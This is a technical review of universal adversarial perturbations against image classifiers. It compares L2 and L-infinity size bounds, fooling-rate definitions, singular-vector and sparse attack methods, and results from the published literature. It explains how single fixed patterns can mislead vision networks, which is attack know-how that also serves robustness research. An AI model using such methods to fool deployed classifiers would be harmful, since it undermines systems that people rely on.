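# Size limits and fooling rates in universal adversarial perturbations under the L2 and L-infinity norms

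## What a universal perturbation is and how its size and success are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "broccoli" or "sea lion". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled photographs. The program receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue) at each pixel, so every possible picture is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries.

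An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that moves the image across a classifier's decision boundary, so the predicted label changes though a person would still see the same object. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes their original method as a search for the shortest change that would turn one image into a chosen wrong class. In one example, the classifier labelled a dog as an ostrich. The minimal perturbation of an image x, written r(x), is the shortest change that gives x any different label. A later algorithm, DeepFool, approximates r(x) by treating the nearby boundaries as flat, stepping towards the closest one, and repeating until the label changes.

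An ordinary adversarial perturbation has to be computed again for each new image. A universal adversarial perturbation (here "universal perturbation") is a single vector v that changes the classifier's output on most inputs it is added to, so an attacker computes it once and then only has to add it to each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and showed that such vectors exist for the image classifiers of the time. Its perturbations changed the label of 78 to 94 percent of test photographs, depending on the network and on how the perturbation's size was limited.

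### The two conditions

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and μ for the distribution from which natural images come. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask for a vector v that meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Condition 1 limits the size of the perturbation v to at most ξ. Size is measured by a norm, written ‖v‖ₚ, which turns a vector into a single number. Condition 2 requires the label to change for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, which is the target fooling rate. So δ is the largest share of inputs that may keep their label. If δ is 0.2, the target fooling rate is 80 percent.

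The literature describes δ in ways that suggest the opposite, starting with the original paper. Its text says that δ "quantifies the desired fooling rate", but its algorithm header lists δ as the "desired accuracy on perturbed samples", which is much closer to the formula. Two surveys, *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) and *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018), repeat the first description next to the 1 − δ that contradicts it. *BackWeak* (2025) uses a better name, "tolerance parameter".

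Other authors changed the formula itself. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, require the probability to be at least δ and set δ at 0.8 or more. The algorithm in *Fast-UAP* (2019) also takes δ as the fooling rate to reach. A δ of 0.8 in these papers therefore means the same as a δ of 0.2 in the original formula. Only the right-hand side of the inequality reliably shows which definition a paper uses.

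The original algorithm enforces the size bound at every step but uses the target fooling rate only as a stopping rule. For each sample image that v does not yet fool, it adds to v the smallest extra change that would move that image across a decision boundary. If the resulting vector is too large, a projection replaces it with the nearest vector within the size bound. The loop ends once the fooling rate on the sample images exceeds 1 − δ. Because the algorithm may never reach that rate, the version in a widely used software library, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), has a maximum number of iterations. *Fast-UAP* reports that when no pixel value could change by more than 10, the original method could not reach a fooling rate of 80 percent on three of the networks tested.

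Nobody can compute the probability in condition 2 exactly, since μ is an abstraction, so experimenters estimate it by counting label changes on a finite set of images, preferably ones not used to compute v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to build each pattern and another 50,000 to test it. With 50,000 independent images and a fooling rate near 80 percent, the sampling error is about 0.2 of a percentage point, which is small compared with most of the differences people argue about.

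### Fooling rate, error rate and targeted success

The fooling rate is the share of images x for which the classifier labels x + v differently from x. It does not depend on the true labels, so an experimenter can measure it on unlabelled photographs, and it is zero when v is zero. The error rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier labels incorrectly. When v is zero, it equals the classifier's error rate on clean images, which is often 20 to 30 percent for ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

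The fooling rate can be well above the drop in accuracy. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to create a universal perturbation and reported accuracy before and after adding it. The accuracy of GoogLeNet, an older image network, fell from 69.8 to 40.6 percent. The fooling rate was therefore at least 29.2 percent, because accuracy cannot drop without labels changing. But GoogLeNet had already mislabeled 30.2 percent of the images, and some of those may have moved from one wrong label to another, which raises the fooling rate without changing accuracy. If the perturbation never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the fooling rate is between 29.2 and 59.4 percent. The same calculation gives 45.2 to 69.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 22.9 to 41.8 percent for ViT-B/16, two newer networks in the same test.

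The fooling rate and the error rate on perturbed images can differ by at most the clean error rate. This difference hardly matters for a classifier that is 99 percent accurate, but for ImageNet models it can be larger than the effect under study, and papers do not always distinguish the two measures carefully. The 2021 survey by Akhtar and colleagues defines the fooling rate in its glossary as the percentage of adversarial images with an incorrect prediction, but then gives a formula that counts label changes. The survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defines it by label changes. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), which presents a way to train networks to resist these perturbations, plots classification accuracy, so its results should be compared with error rates.

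A targeted perturbation must push inputs into one chosen class t, which is harder than causing just any misclassification. The natural score is the targeted success rate, the share of inputs for which k(x + v) = t. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) keeps the two-condition definition, requiring the perturbation's size to stay under a bound and the targeted success rate to exceed 1 − δ.

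Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, scored the same perturbations both ways. One was designed to make the network VGG-16 classify every image as a sea lion. On VGG-16 it changed the label of 93.6 percent of images and sent 82.9 percent into the sea lion class. They then tested its transfer (the effect of a perturbation on a model other than the one it came from) by adding it to the inputs of ResNet-152. It changed 36.7 percent of labels there but sent only 0.01 percent of images into the sea lion class, so the attack was moderately successful at changing labels but almost completely failed to produce the intended one.

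The targeted success rate can be above zero even without a perturbation. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, count every perturbed image classified as t, including those that were already classified that way. For an accurate classifier, the rate therefore starts at about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equally common classes, and at about 0.1 percent on ImageNet, which is negligible. A thesis by Şen (2022), *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Alternating Loss Functions*, mixes the targeted success rate with the fooling rate. Its formal problem statement counts images that reach the target class, while its pseudocode counts incorrect predictions. The two rates will be close for a strong targeted pattern, but they can differ, as the ResNet-152 result shows.

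### The L2 and L-infinity norms

This literature mostly uses two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²), where d is the number of values in the picture. A bound on it limits the total squared change but not how that change is distributed across the picture. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, max |vᵢ|. A bound on it limits each change separately, however many values change. To bring a perturbation that is too large back within the bound, projection shrinks the whole vector by a common factor under L2, but cuts back only the values that exceed the bound under L-infinity.

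For every vector,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

and the gap between the two ends is enormous for pictures. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes d = 150,528 and √d about 388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a size bound of 2,000 for the L2 norm and 10 for the L-infinity norm, on pixel values that run from 0 to 255. Many later papers kept both numbers, so it is worth working out what they allow.

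A pattern that changes every value by plus or minus 10 satisfies the L-infinity bound of 10. Its L2 norm is 10 × 388, or about 3,880, which is nearly twice the L2 bound of 2,000. Because energy scales with the square of the L2 norm, the pattern has almost four times the energy that the L2 bound allows.

The L2 bound of 2,000 allows a change of about 5.2 per value if the change is spread evenly, roughly half of what the L-infinity bound permits. It also allows a perturbation that changes only 61 values, each by the full 255. That is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white (or the reverse) in a picture of some 50,000 pixels. Such a perturbation exceeds the L-infinity bound by a factor of 25.

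Neither region contains the other. The pattern with plus or minus 10 everywhere is inside the L-infinity region but outside the L2 one. The vector of 61 extreme values is inside the L2 region but outside the L-infinity one, as is a vector that changes a single value by 11. Many vectors satisfy both bounds. For example, a pattern of plus or minus 10 does if it changes no more than 40,000 values, about 27 percent of the picture. Cutting the L-infinity bound to about 5.2, or the L2 bound to 10, would make one region contain the other.

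Fooling rates at L2 = 2,000 and L-infinity = 10 are measured with unequal perturbation budgets. If a network is fooled more often under one of these limits, part of the reason may be that the experimenter allowed a larger perturbation.

Akhtar and colleagues note in the 2017 defence paper that both bounds are about 4 percent of the corresponding image norm, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the average ImageNet picture has an L2 norm of about 50,000 and an L-infinity norm of about 250. This comparison understates the relative size of the L-infinity bound, because a picture's L-infinity norm is just its brightest value, which is close to 255 in almost any photograph with a patch of white. An L2 norm of 50,000 corresponds to a typical value (strictly, a root mean square) of about 129. Measured against that, the pattern with plus or minus 10 everywhere is 7.8 percent of the picture,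 and the L2 bound is 4 percent.

The same L2 bound also allows a larger change per value in a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 values, the square root of which is about 55. An L2 norm of 2,000 would therefore mean a change of 36 per value, seven times the figure for ImageNet. Hirano and Takemoto account for this by expressing the size of each perturbation as a percentage of the average image norm, which is 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet. An L-infinity bound needs no such correction because it does not depend on the number of values.

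Neither norm measures whether people can see the pattern, although that is usually the reason for having a bound at all.

### Pixel scales and normalised inputs

Many programs store pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 255. Both norms scale in proportion, so dividing a bound by 255 converts it to the 0–1 scale. The L-infinity bound of 10 becomes 10/255, or about 0.039, and the L2 bound of 2,000 becomes about 7.84. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports that an L-infinity bound of 10/255 is the most common choice in earlier work. When a paper does not make the scale clear, readers can usually infer it from the size of the bound. An L-infinity bound of 8, for example, is too large for the 0–1 scale.

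The size of a perturbation is easier to get wrong when inputs are normalised. Wang and colleagues point out that models in current software libraries require pictures with a fixed mean and standard deviation. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet takes values between 0 and 1, subtracts the mean of each colour channel, and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect a perturbation v, because the mean cancels in the difference between x + v and x, but dividing by the standard deviation makes every change more than four times larger.

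| Quantity | 0–255 scale | 0–1 scale | Normalised inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity bound | 10 | 0.039 | about 0.17 |
| L2 bound | 2,000 | 7.84 | about 35 |
| Largest L2 norm within the L-infinity bound (224 × 224 × 3) | 3,880 | 15.2 | about 67 |

If the bound of 10/255 is applied directly to normalised inputs, the real limit is about 2.2 steps on the 0–255 scale instead of 10, and the network looks far more robust than it is. Applying a bound meant for normalised inputs to unnormalised values makes the attack look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues tighten their size bound from 85 to 35 during a run. Read as an L2 norm, 35 is about 2,000 on the 0–255 scale if it applies to normalised inputs, and about 8,900 if it applies to values between 0 and 1. The three standard deviations differ slightly, so they also turn the L2 ball into a slightly squashed ellipsoid, but this hardly matters.

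*BackWeak* also requires x + v to stay between 0 and 1, since an image file cannot hold values outside its range. Applied to every x, this condition would rule out almost every perturbation, because v could not increase a value that is already at the maximum in even one picture. In practice attackers add v and then clip the sum, as Chaubey and colleagues describe for one method that uses a generative network. The change that reaches the classifier is then a little smaller than v on very bright or very dark pictures, and no longer quite the same for every input. This matters little for changes of 10, but it does matter for the 61 extreme values above, because a change of 255 takes full effect only on a value that starts at the opposite end of the scale.

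### Three forms of the problem

The original definition fixes both ξ and δ, and any vector that satisfies the two conditions qualifies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their algorithm is meant to find a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one, and that shuffling the sample images produces a different one each time. A study of the trade-off has to vary ξ, δ, or both.

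The most common approach fixes the size of the perturbation v and maximises the fooling rate. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) divides attacks on single images into those that maximise success within a given size budget and those that minimise the size of the change. It finds the first kind more straightforward and the second slow and cumbersome. The fooling rate is hard to maximise directly because it counts changed labels, and a tiny adjustment to v usually changes none, so there is no gradient to follow. *Universal Adversarial Training* maximises the network's training loss instead. The loss on a single image can grow without limit, so a vector that produces a very high loss on one image could beat a vector that fools thousands. Capping the loss for each image prevents this.

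An experimenter can fix the fooling rate at 1 − δ and look for the smallest ‖v‖ that achieves it. Şen's thesis does this, but keeps the fooling rate close to the chosen level rather than only above it. The reason is that the fooling rates of strong universal perturbations tend to climb to 100 percent quickly and uncontrollably, which makes it impossible to find out how small a perturbation could be if fooling half the images were enough.

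Let F(ξ) be the highest fooling rate that any vector of size at most ξ can achieve. F never falls as ξ grows, because every vector allowed under a small bound is also allowed under a larger one. In the first form of the problem, we fix the size and maximise the fooling rate. In the second, we fix the fooling rate and minimise the size. With perfect optimisation, both would give the same curve. Real algorithms are imperfect, so experiments of the first form may give fooling rates that are too low, and experiments of the second form may give sizes that are too large. An algorithm's failure to reach a target is therefore weak evidence that no vector could reach it.

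Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew the curve by computing one universal perturbation at an L2 norm of 2,000 and multiplying it by different factors to get the other sizes. This measures the fooling rate along a single direction, so it gives a lower bound on F(ξ). The bound may be loose far from 2,000, where another direction might give a higher fooling rate. Hirano and Takemoto generated new perturbations for different sizes, which takes more computation.

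A third option is to combine both aims into one score, a weighted fooling rate minus a weighted size, and to vary the weights. Wang and colleagues advise against this because, in general, weighted sums can miss parts of a trade-off that is not convex. The objection has some force here. If the curve starts out nearly flat, climbs steeply and then levels off near 100 percent, no choice of weights will select a point on the lower part of the climb, so a researcher interested in small perturbations would get no results there. Their own method sets a limit on the size and subtracts a penalty proportional to any excess, which is the first form of the problem with a soft limit.

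## Theory: how the choice of norm shapes the strongest perturbation

The trade-off between size and fooling rate has an exact solution for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights (one for each input value), w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and b is a constant. It gives one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Adding a perturbation v changes the score by w·v, which is the same for every input. The strongest universal perturbation is therefore the vector that makes w·v as large as the size bound allows, or its negative, depending on which class the attacker wants to push across the boundary.

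### The strongest vector under each norm

Under an L2 bound of ξ, only the direction of v is left to choose. The shift is ‖w‖₂ · ‖v‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and v, so the best v points along w:

v = ξ · w / ‖w‖₂, with a shift of ξ · ‖w‖₂

Under an L-infinity bound, the attacker can set each vᵢ separately to anything between −ξ and ξ. The best choice is +ξ where the weight is positive and −ξ where it is negative:

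v = ξ · sign(w), with a shift of ξ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ξ · ‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute values ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm. Both results are cases of Hölder's inequality. If a perturbation's Lp norm is at most ξ, the largest shift it can cause is ξ · ‖w‖ₚ*, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The Lp* norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses this formula to explain why inputs with many values are easy to attack. Each value changes imperceptibly, but all the changes push the score the same way. Random noise is much weaker because its contributions mostly cancel. According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), to fool a typical linear classifier, noise has to be larger than the best perturbation by a factor of order √d (about 388 for ImageNet)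 for any p above 1. In that paper's examples of single-image perturbations for the network VGG-19, the changes spread over all pixels as p grows and gather in a few as p approaches 1.

### The size–fooling curve of a linear classifier

Suppose v lowers every score by S. An input with a positive score changes its label if that score was below S. An input with a negative score moves further from the boundary and keeps its label. The fooling rate is therefore the share of all inputs with scores between 0 and S.

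An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary in the norm that limits v, which equals the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖ₚ*. The size–fooling curve is therefore a cumulative distribution of margins. At each ξ, it gives the share of inputs that are on the attacked side of the boundary and have a margin of at most ξ. Using −v attacks the other side instead, but no single vector can attack both.

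If a classifier gives each of two labels to half the inputs, no single perturbation vector can fool it on more than half of them, however large the vector is. This limit does not apply to perturbations computed separately for each image.

The ceiling on the fooling rate is higher with more classes. When v is very large, a linear classifier generally assigns every perturbed input to the same class, so only inputs already assigned to that class keep their label. With 1,000 equally common classes, the fooling rate can approach 99.9 percent, so rates of 80 or 90 percent on ImageNet do not conflict with this argument.

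Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proved that switching norms only rescales a linear classifier's curve along the size axis, because the margins in any two norms differ by a constant factor. Their theorem is about perturbations computed for each input, but the result carries over to universal perturbations because their curve is based on the same margins, limited to those on one side.

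The linear model fails for curved boundaries. In one example, the boundary is a parabola and every data point is at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from 0 to 100 percent at a single size, while the L-infinity curve climbs in steps because the same points are at different L-infinity distances. A linear model therefore cannot explain why two measured curves differ in shape as well as scale.

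### Comparing the norms at matched sizes

For a classifier with four input values and weights w = (3, 1, 1, 1), the L2 norm of w is √12, or about 3.46, and the L1 norm is 6.

- With an L2 bound of 1, the best vector is about (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29), and the shift is 3.46.
- With an L-infinity bound of 0.5, the best vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the shift is 3.0.

The second vector also has an L2 norm of 1, so both have the same energy. The L2 vector puts three quarters of it on the value with the large weight, whereas the L-infinity vector has to spread it evenly.

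In this comparison, the L-infinity optimum can never be stronger than the L2 optimum. The vectors allowed by the L-infinity bound form a cube that fits inside the L2 ball of radius 1, touching its surface only at the corners. An attacker limited by L2 can therefore use every vector in the cube, as well as others outside it. This also holds for deep networks, since it depends only on which region contains the other. In the linear case, the two optima are equally strong only if all the weights have the same absolute value.

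To match an L-infinity bound of ξ, the L2 bound has to be ξ√d. The L-infinity shift is then a fraction c of the L2 shift, where

c = ‖w‖₁ / (√d · ‖w‖₂)

In the example, c is 0.87. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero and d is large, c is about 0.80, so the L-infinity attack would shift a linear classifier's output about a fifth less than the L2 attack. If one weight dominates the others, c falls towards 1/√d, and the L-infinity attack has almost no effect by comparison.

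The usual ImageNet bounds of 2,000 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity allow the L-infinity attack nearly twice the L2 norm, so its shift is 1.94c times the L2 shift, or 1.55 times for normally distributed weights. The L-infinity attack would be stronger whenever c is above about 0.52, but only because it is allowed a larger L2 norm. Setting both bounds to the same number would favor it much more, since every perturbation within the L2 bound would also be within the L-infinity bound. Göpfert and colleagues note that their L-infinity curve is never below their L2 curve at the same numerical size.

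### Singular vectors of a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of v differs from image to image, so no single w applies to all of them. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced w with a linear approximation of the network up to one hidden layer, an intermediate stage whose outputs feed the next stage. For a small v, that layer's outputs on image x change by approximately J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each pixel value. They reasoned that a large enough change in these outputs should carry through the remaining layers and change the label.

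For a batch of images x₁, x₂, … they looked for the vector v that maximises

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = ξ

The solution is called a (p,q)-singular vector. The exponent p sets the norm that limits the perturbation. The exponent q, chosen separately, sets how the disturbances in the hidden layer are added up, and a large q gives most of the weight to the outputs that change most. This objective is a substitute for the fooling rate, but it doesn't count labels or use any information about where the decision boundaries are.

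Stacking the matrices J(xⱼ) on top of one another gives one enormous matrix J. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, it would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using a power method, which only needs the products of J and its transpose Jᵀ with a vector. Write ψᵣ(z) for the operation that replaces each entry zᵢ with sign(zᵢ)|zᵢ|^(r−1). Each round then has four steps:

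1. Compute Jv, the change in every hidden output on every image.
2. Apply ψ_q, which exaggerates the larger changes if q is above 2.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ, which converts the result into a list g with one entry for each pixel value.
4. Replace v with ψₚ*(g), rescaled to the permitted size.

The update is v ← ψₚ*(Jᵀψ_q(Jv)), followed by rescaling. The last step solves the linear problem again with g in place of w, and this is where the norm shapes the pattern. For p = ∞, p* is 1 and the exponent p* − 1 is 0, so only the sign of each entry of g remains. Every pixel value changes by exactly plus or minus the bound, except where g is zero. For p = 2, the exponent is 1 and v stays proportional to g, so pixel values with more influence on the layer change more.

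The flat L-infinity pattern comes from the optimization problem rather than the algorithm. The objective is convex, and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, where every value is at its limit.

The norm also affects how hard the problem is to solve. When p = q = 2, the method is the ordinary power method for the largest singular value, which is easy to compute. A table in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) lists the exact problem as NP-hard for p = ∞ with q = 1 or q = 2, so no efficient general method is known. In these cases, a power method may stop at a vector that is only locally best.

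The case p = q = ∞ is also easy to solve exactly: the solution is the sign pattern of the row of J with the largest L1 norm. Each row belongs to one hidden output on one image, so this solution is not very useful for a universal attack.

### The fast gradient sign method is the case p = ∞

Khrulkov and Oseledets present the fast gradient sign method, an early attack on single images, as a special case of their own attack. The fast gradient sign method adds ξ · sign(g) to an image, where g is the gradient of the network's loss at that image. They recover it by using a batch of one image and replacing the hidden layer with the loss, which turns J into a single row. They then state that sign(g) solves the problem for p = 1 and a size of 1.

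The derivation gives p = ∞, not the p = 1 that Khrulkov and Oseledets state. With a single row g, the task is to maximise |g·v|. Roth and colleagues derive the best vector for all three common norms: g/‖g‖₂ for p = 2, sign(g) for p = ∞, and for p = 1 a vector that is non-zero only where |g| is largest. The sign vector also violates the L1 constraint, since its L1 norm on a standard ImageNet input with no zero gradients is 150,528 instead of 1. The slip may come from the dual exponent, which is 1 when p is infinite. It doesn't affect Khrulkov and Oseledets' experiments, which use p = ∞ throughout.

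### Fooling rates from 64 images

For their main test, Khrulkov and Oseledets set p = ∞, q = 10 and a size bound of 10 on the 0–255 scale. They computed every perturbation from the same 64 images and measured its fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

| Network | Layer with the highest fooling rate | Fooling rate | Other three layers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Second pooling layer | 60% | 33–52% |
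| VGG-16 | Second pooling layer | 52% | 39–50% |
| ResNet50 | First convolution | 44% | 34–35% |

The method needs few images, and a batch of 16 was enough for a 56 percent fooling rate on VGG-19. In a separate comparison using q = 5, which was close to the best value on that network, the singular-vector method levelled off at roughly 63 percent, while the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20 percent from 128 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that q = 5 is easier to optimise than q = 10 because it is a smoother substitute for q = ∞. Judging by the single-row solution at q = ∞, q = 5 may also work well because a lower q makes the perturbation effective on more of the images.

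Two results suggest that the objective is only loosely related to the fooling rate. First, on VGG-19, the pattern for the second pooling layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled 60 percent of images, while the pattern for a later layer had a singular value of 3,064 and fooled 52 percent. Singular values from different layers aren't strictly comparable, because the layers' outputs have different scales, but a larger singular value clearly didn't mean a higher fooling rate. Second, the pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60 percent of images, while VGG-16's own pattern fooled it on 52 percent. The VGG-19 pattern also fooled ResNet50 on 47 percent of images, compared with 44 percent for ResNet50's own pattern. All of these patterns obey the same bound, so the ones computed on VGG-16 and ResNet50 cannot be the strongest possible against those networks.

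Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, reran the method on nine other networks with the same size bound and 256 images, searching over layers and values of q. For most networks a low q worked better, contrary to the 2017 result. Fooling rates on the network each pattern came from ranged from 13.5 percent on EfficientNetB3 to 50 percent on ResNet101, all below the 60 percent on VGG-19. The rate on ViT, a transformer-based image classifier, was 26 percent. Some patterns did far better on another network. Those from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 fooled InceptionV3 on 90 and 88 percent of images, while InceptionV3's own pattern fooled it on 28 percent.

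None of these experiments compares p = 2 with p = ∞. They support the idea of attacking a linear approximation, but the claims about which norm is stronger rest on geometric arguments.

### Rescaling and the limits of linearity

Khrulkov and Oseledets consider it an advantage that their perturbation needs computing only once and can then be rescaled to any other size. This holds exactly for the linearised objective, where doubling v doubles J(x)v and so the best direction does not depend on ξ. Rescaling only works within one norm, though, because shrinking a plus-or-minus pattern never turns it into the L2 solution.

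For the fooling rate, the claim holds only while J(x) stays roughly constant between x and x + v. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The network's scores are exactly linear while no unit switches between these two states. When units switch, the Jacobian changes, and a direction chosen at x may no longer be the best.

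Roth and colleagues computed perturbations for individual images on a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian. But the normally trained network departed from its linear approximation much faster than one trained to resist attacks, which stayed close to linear up to the perturbation size used in its training. The normal network's largest singular value also grew with distance from the image, so the Jacobian at the image understates how sensitive the network is a little further out.

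Even if the classifier is exactly linear around each image, a universal perturbation needs a single direction that works for many images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives a condition for this in two-class problems under the L2 norm. Let η(x) be the direction of the score's gradient at x, scaled to length 1, and average the matrix ηηᵀ over the inputs on the attacked side. The eigenvalues of this average add up to 1. If the largest is s, with unit eigenvector v, then the gradient's component along v has at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but at most a share (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of those inputs. With s = 0.9, the component is at least half the gradient's length for at least about 87 percent of them. This justifies using a leading singular vector whenever one eigenvalue dominates.

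(The formula that Dohmatob and colleagues use to estimate the matrix from data subtracts the mean direction first. The proof needs the version without that step. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean would leave nothing.)

Dohmatob and colleagues use this alignment to derive a lower bound on the fooling rate that has the same form as the linear result. The rate is at least the share of inputs whose margin (the score divided by the length of its gradient) is below αξ/2, minus the shares with poorly aligned or weak gradients. The guarantee holds only for perturbation sizes ξ up to αβ/L, where β is a minimum gradient length and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. A more sharply curved score has a larger L, so the guarantee covers a smaller range of sizes. They also show that this limit on ξ cannot be dropped in general.

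Their definition of fooling rate favors the attacker more than the one for a fixed vector, in two ways. It counts only inputs on the attacked side, so a rate of 100 percent means fooling 50 percent of a balanced set. It also lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign and length for each input along a single direction. If the gradients line up with v on some images and with −v on others, a single fixed vector fools fewer inputs than the bound implies.

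One result requires no alignment. Suppose the region with one label is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the inputs are spread uniformly inside it. Any vector of L2 norm ξ then moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−dξ²/8) of them outside the ball. For d = 784, the size of a small greyscale digit image, a vector of norm 0.2 in a random direction moves at least 98 percent of the inputs out. Such a small vector is enough because almost all the volume of the ball is close to its surface. But this is a poor model of the networks in the experiments, since natural images do not fill their decision regions uniformly and random noise of modest size rarely fools image classifiers.

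### Limiting the number of changed pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues added a third kind of constraint to the singular-vector method, a cap k on the number of values that v may change. This count is usually written ‖v‖₀ and called the L0 norm, although it is not a true norm. In the linear model with an L-infinity bound of ξ, the best vector changes only the k values with the largest absolute weights, each by ξ, and the shift is ξ times the sum of those absolute weights. For w = (3, 1, 1, 1), changing only the first value by 1 gives a shift of 3, the same as changing all four by 0.5, and both changes have an L2 norm of 1.

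The algorithm follows the power method, except that before taking signs in the last step, it sets all but the k largest entries of g to zero. It lowers k gradually over the rounds because an abrupt cut tends to give a poor solution. Kuvshinova and colleagues compared a sparse perturbation, allowed to change 5 percent of the pixels, with the dense version, which changes every pixel. The sparse perturbation fooled ResNet101 on 94.6 percent of images, against 50 percent for the dense one. The rates were 89 against 34 percent on DenseNet161 and 52.5 against 26 percent on ViT, but only 15 against 13.5 percent on EfficientNetB3.

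The sparse pattern could change a value by up to 1 on the 0–1 scale, the full range from black to white, while the dense pattern was limited to 10/255. On a 224 × 224 image, 5 percent of the pixels is about 2,509. Changing one colour channel in each by 1 gives an L2 norm of about 50, and changing all three gives about 87, compared with 15.2 for the dense pattern. Clipping to the valid pixel range reduces the real change somewhat, but the sparse attack still had several times the L2 budget.

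In a second experiment, Kuvshinova and colleagues reduced k until the sparse attack only matched the dense attack's fooling rate. On four networks, this required changing between 0.27 and 0.56 percent of the pixels. Before clipping, the sparse pattern's L2 norm is about 0.8 to 1.1 times the dense pattern's if each selected pixel changes in one channel, and 1.3 to 1.9 times if it changes in all three. Most of the sparse attack's advantage when changing 5 percent of the pixels therefore disappears once the two patterns have similar L2 norms.

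## Theory: what the geometry of decision boundaries predicts

The singular-vector method attacks a network's hidden layers without using the location of its decision boundaries. A second line of theory is based on the orientation and curvature of those boundaries near typical images.

### Why small universal perturbations are surprising

Almost every photograph lies close to a decision boundary. If r(x) is the minimal perturbation that changes the network's label for image x, the 2016 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d · ‖r(x)‖ at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. This gives r(x) an L2 norm of about 52, roughly a thousandth of the norm of an average picture. But r(x) differs from image to image, and nothing guarantees that one vector will work for many of them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the per-image and universal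 claims have their quantifiers in opposite orders, so every input may have some perturbation that fools the network even if no single perturbation fools it on most inputs.

Random noise, the baseline, needs a norm of about √d · ‖r(x)‖ to cross a flat boundary, because a random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d along r(x). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this holds up to constants for nonlinear classifiers too, provided the boundary is flat enough. In their analysis, an attacker who searches a random m-dimensional subspace for the best perturbation of each image needs a norm of about √(d/m) · ‖r(x)‖.

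A universal perturbation of norm 2,000 is enough. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, it would need a norm of around 20,000, because no direction would be better than any other and the best universal perturbation would be about as weak as random noise. Random vectors of norm 2,000 fool the network on only 10 percent of images. Such a vector typically has a component of about 5 along any one direction, a tenth of the distance to the boundary, so the fooled images were presumably unusually close to a boundary.

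The proof requires the boundary to be extremely flat. For a single random direction on ImageNet, the curvature multiplied by ‖r(x)‖ must stay below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, even where the boundary curves most sharply. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* requires only that, with high probability, the boundary near each image lies between two parallel planes. This weaker condition matters because a boundary can be almost flat along nearly every random direction and still bend sharply along a few rare ones.

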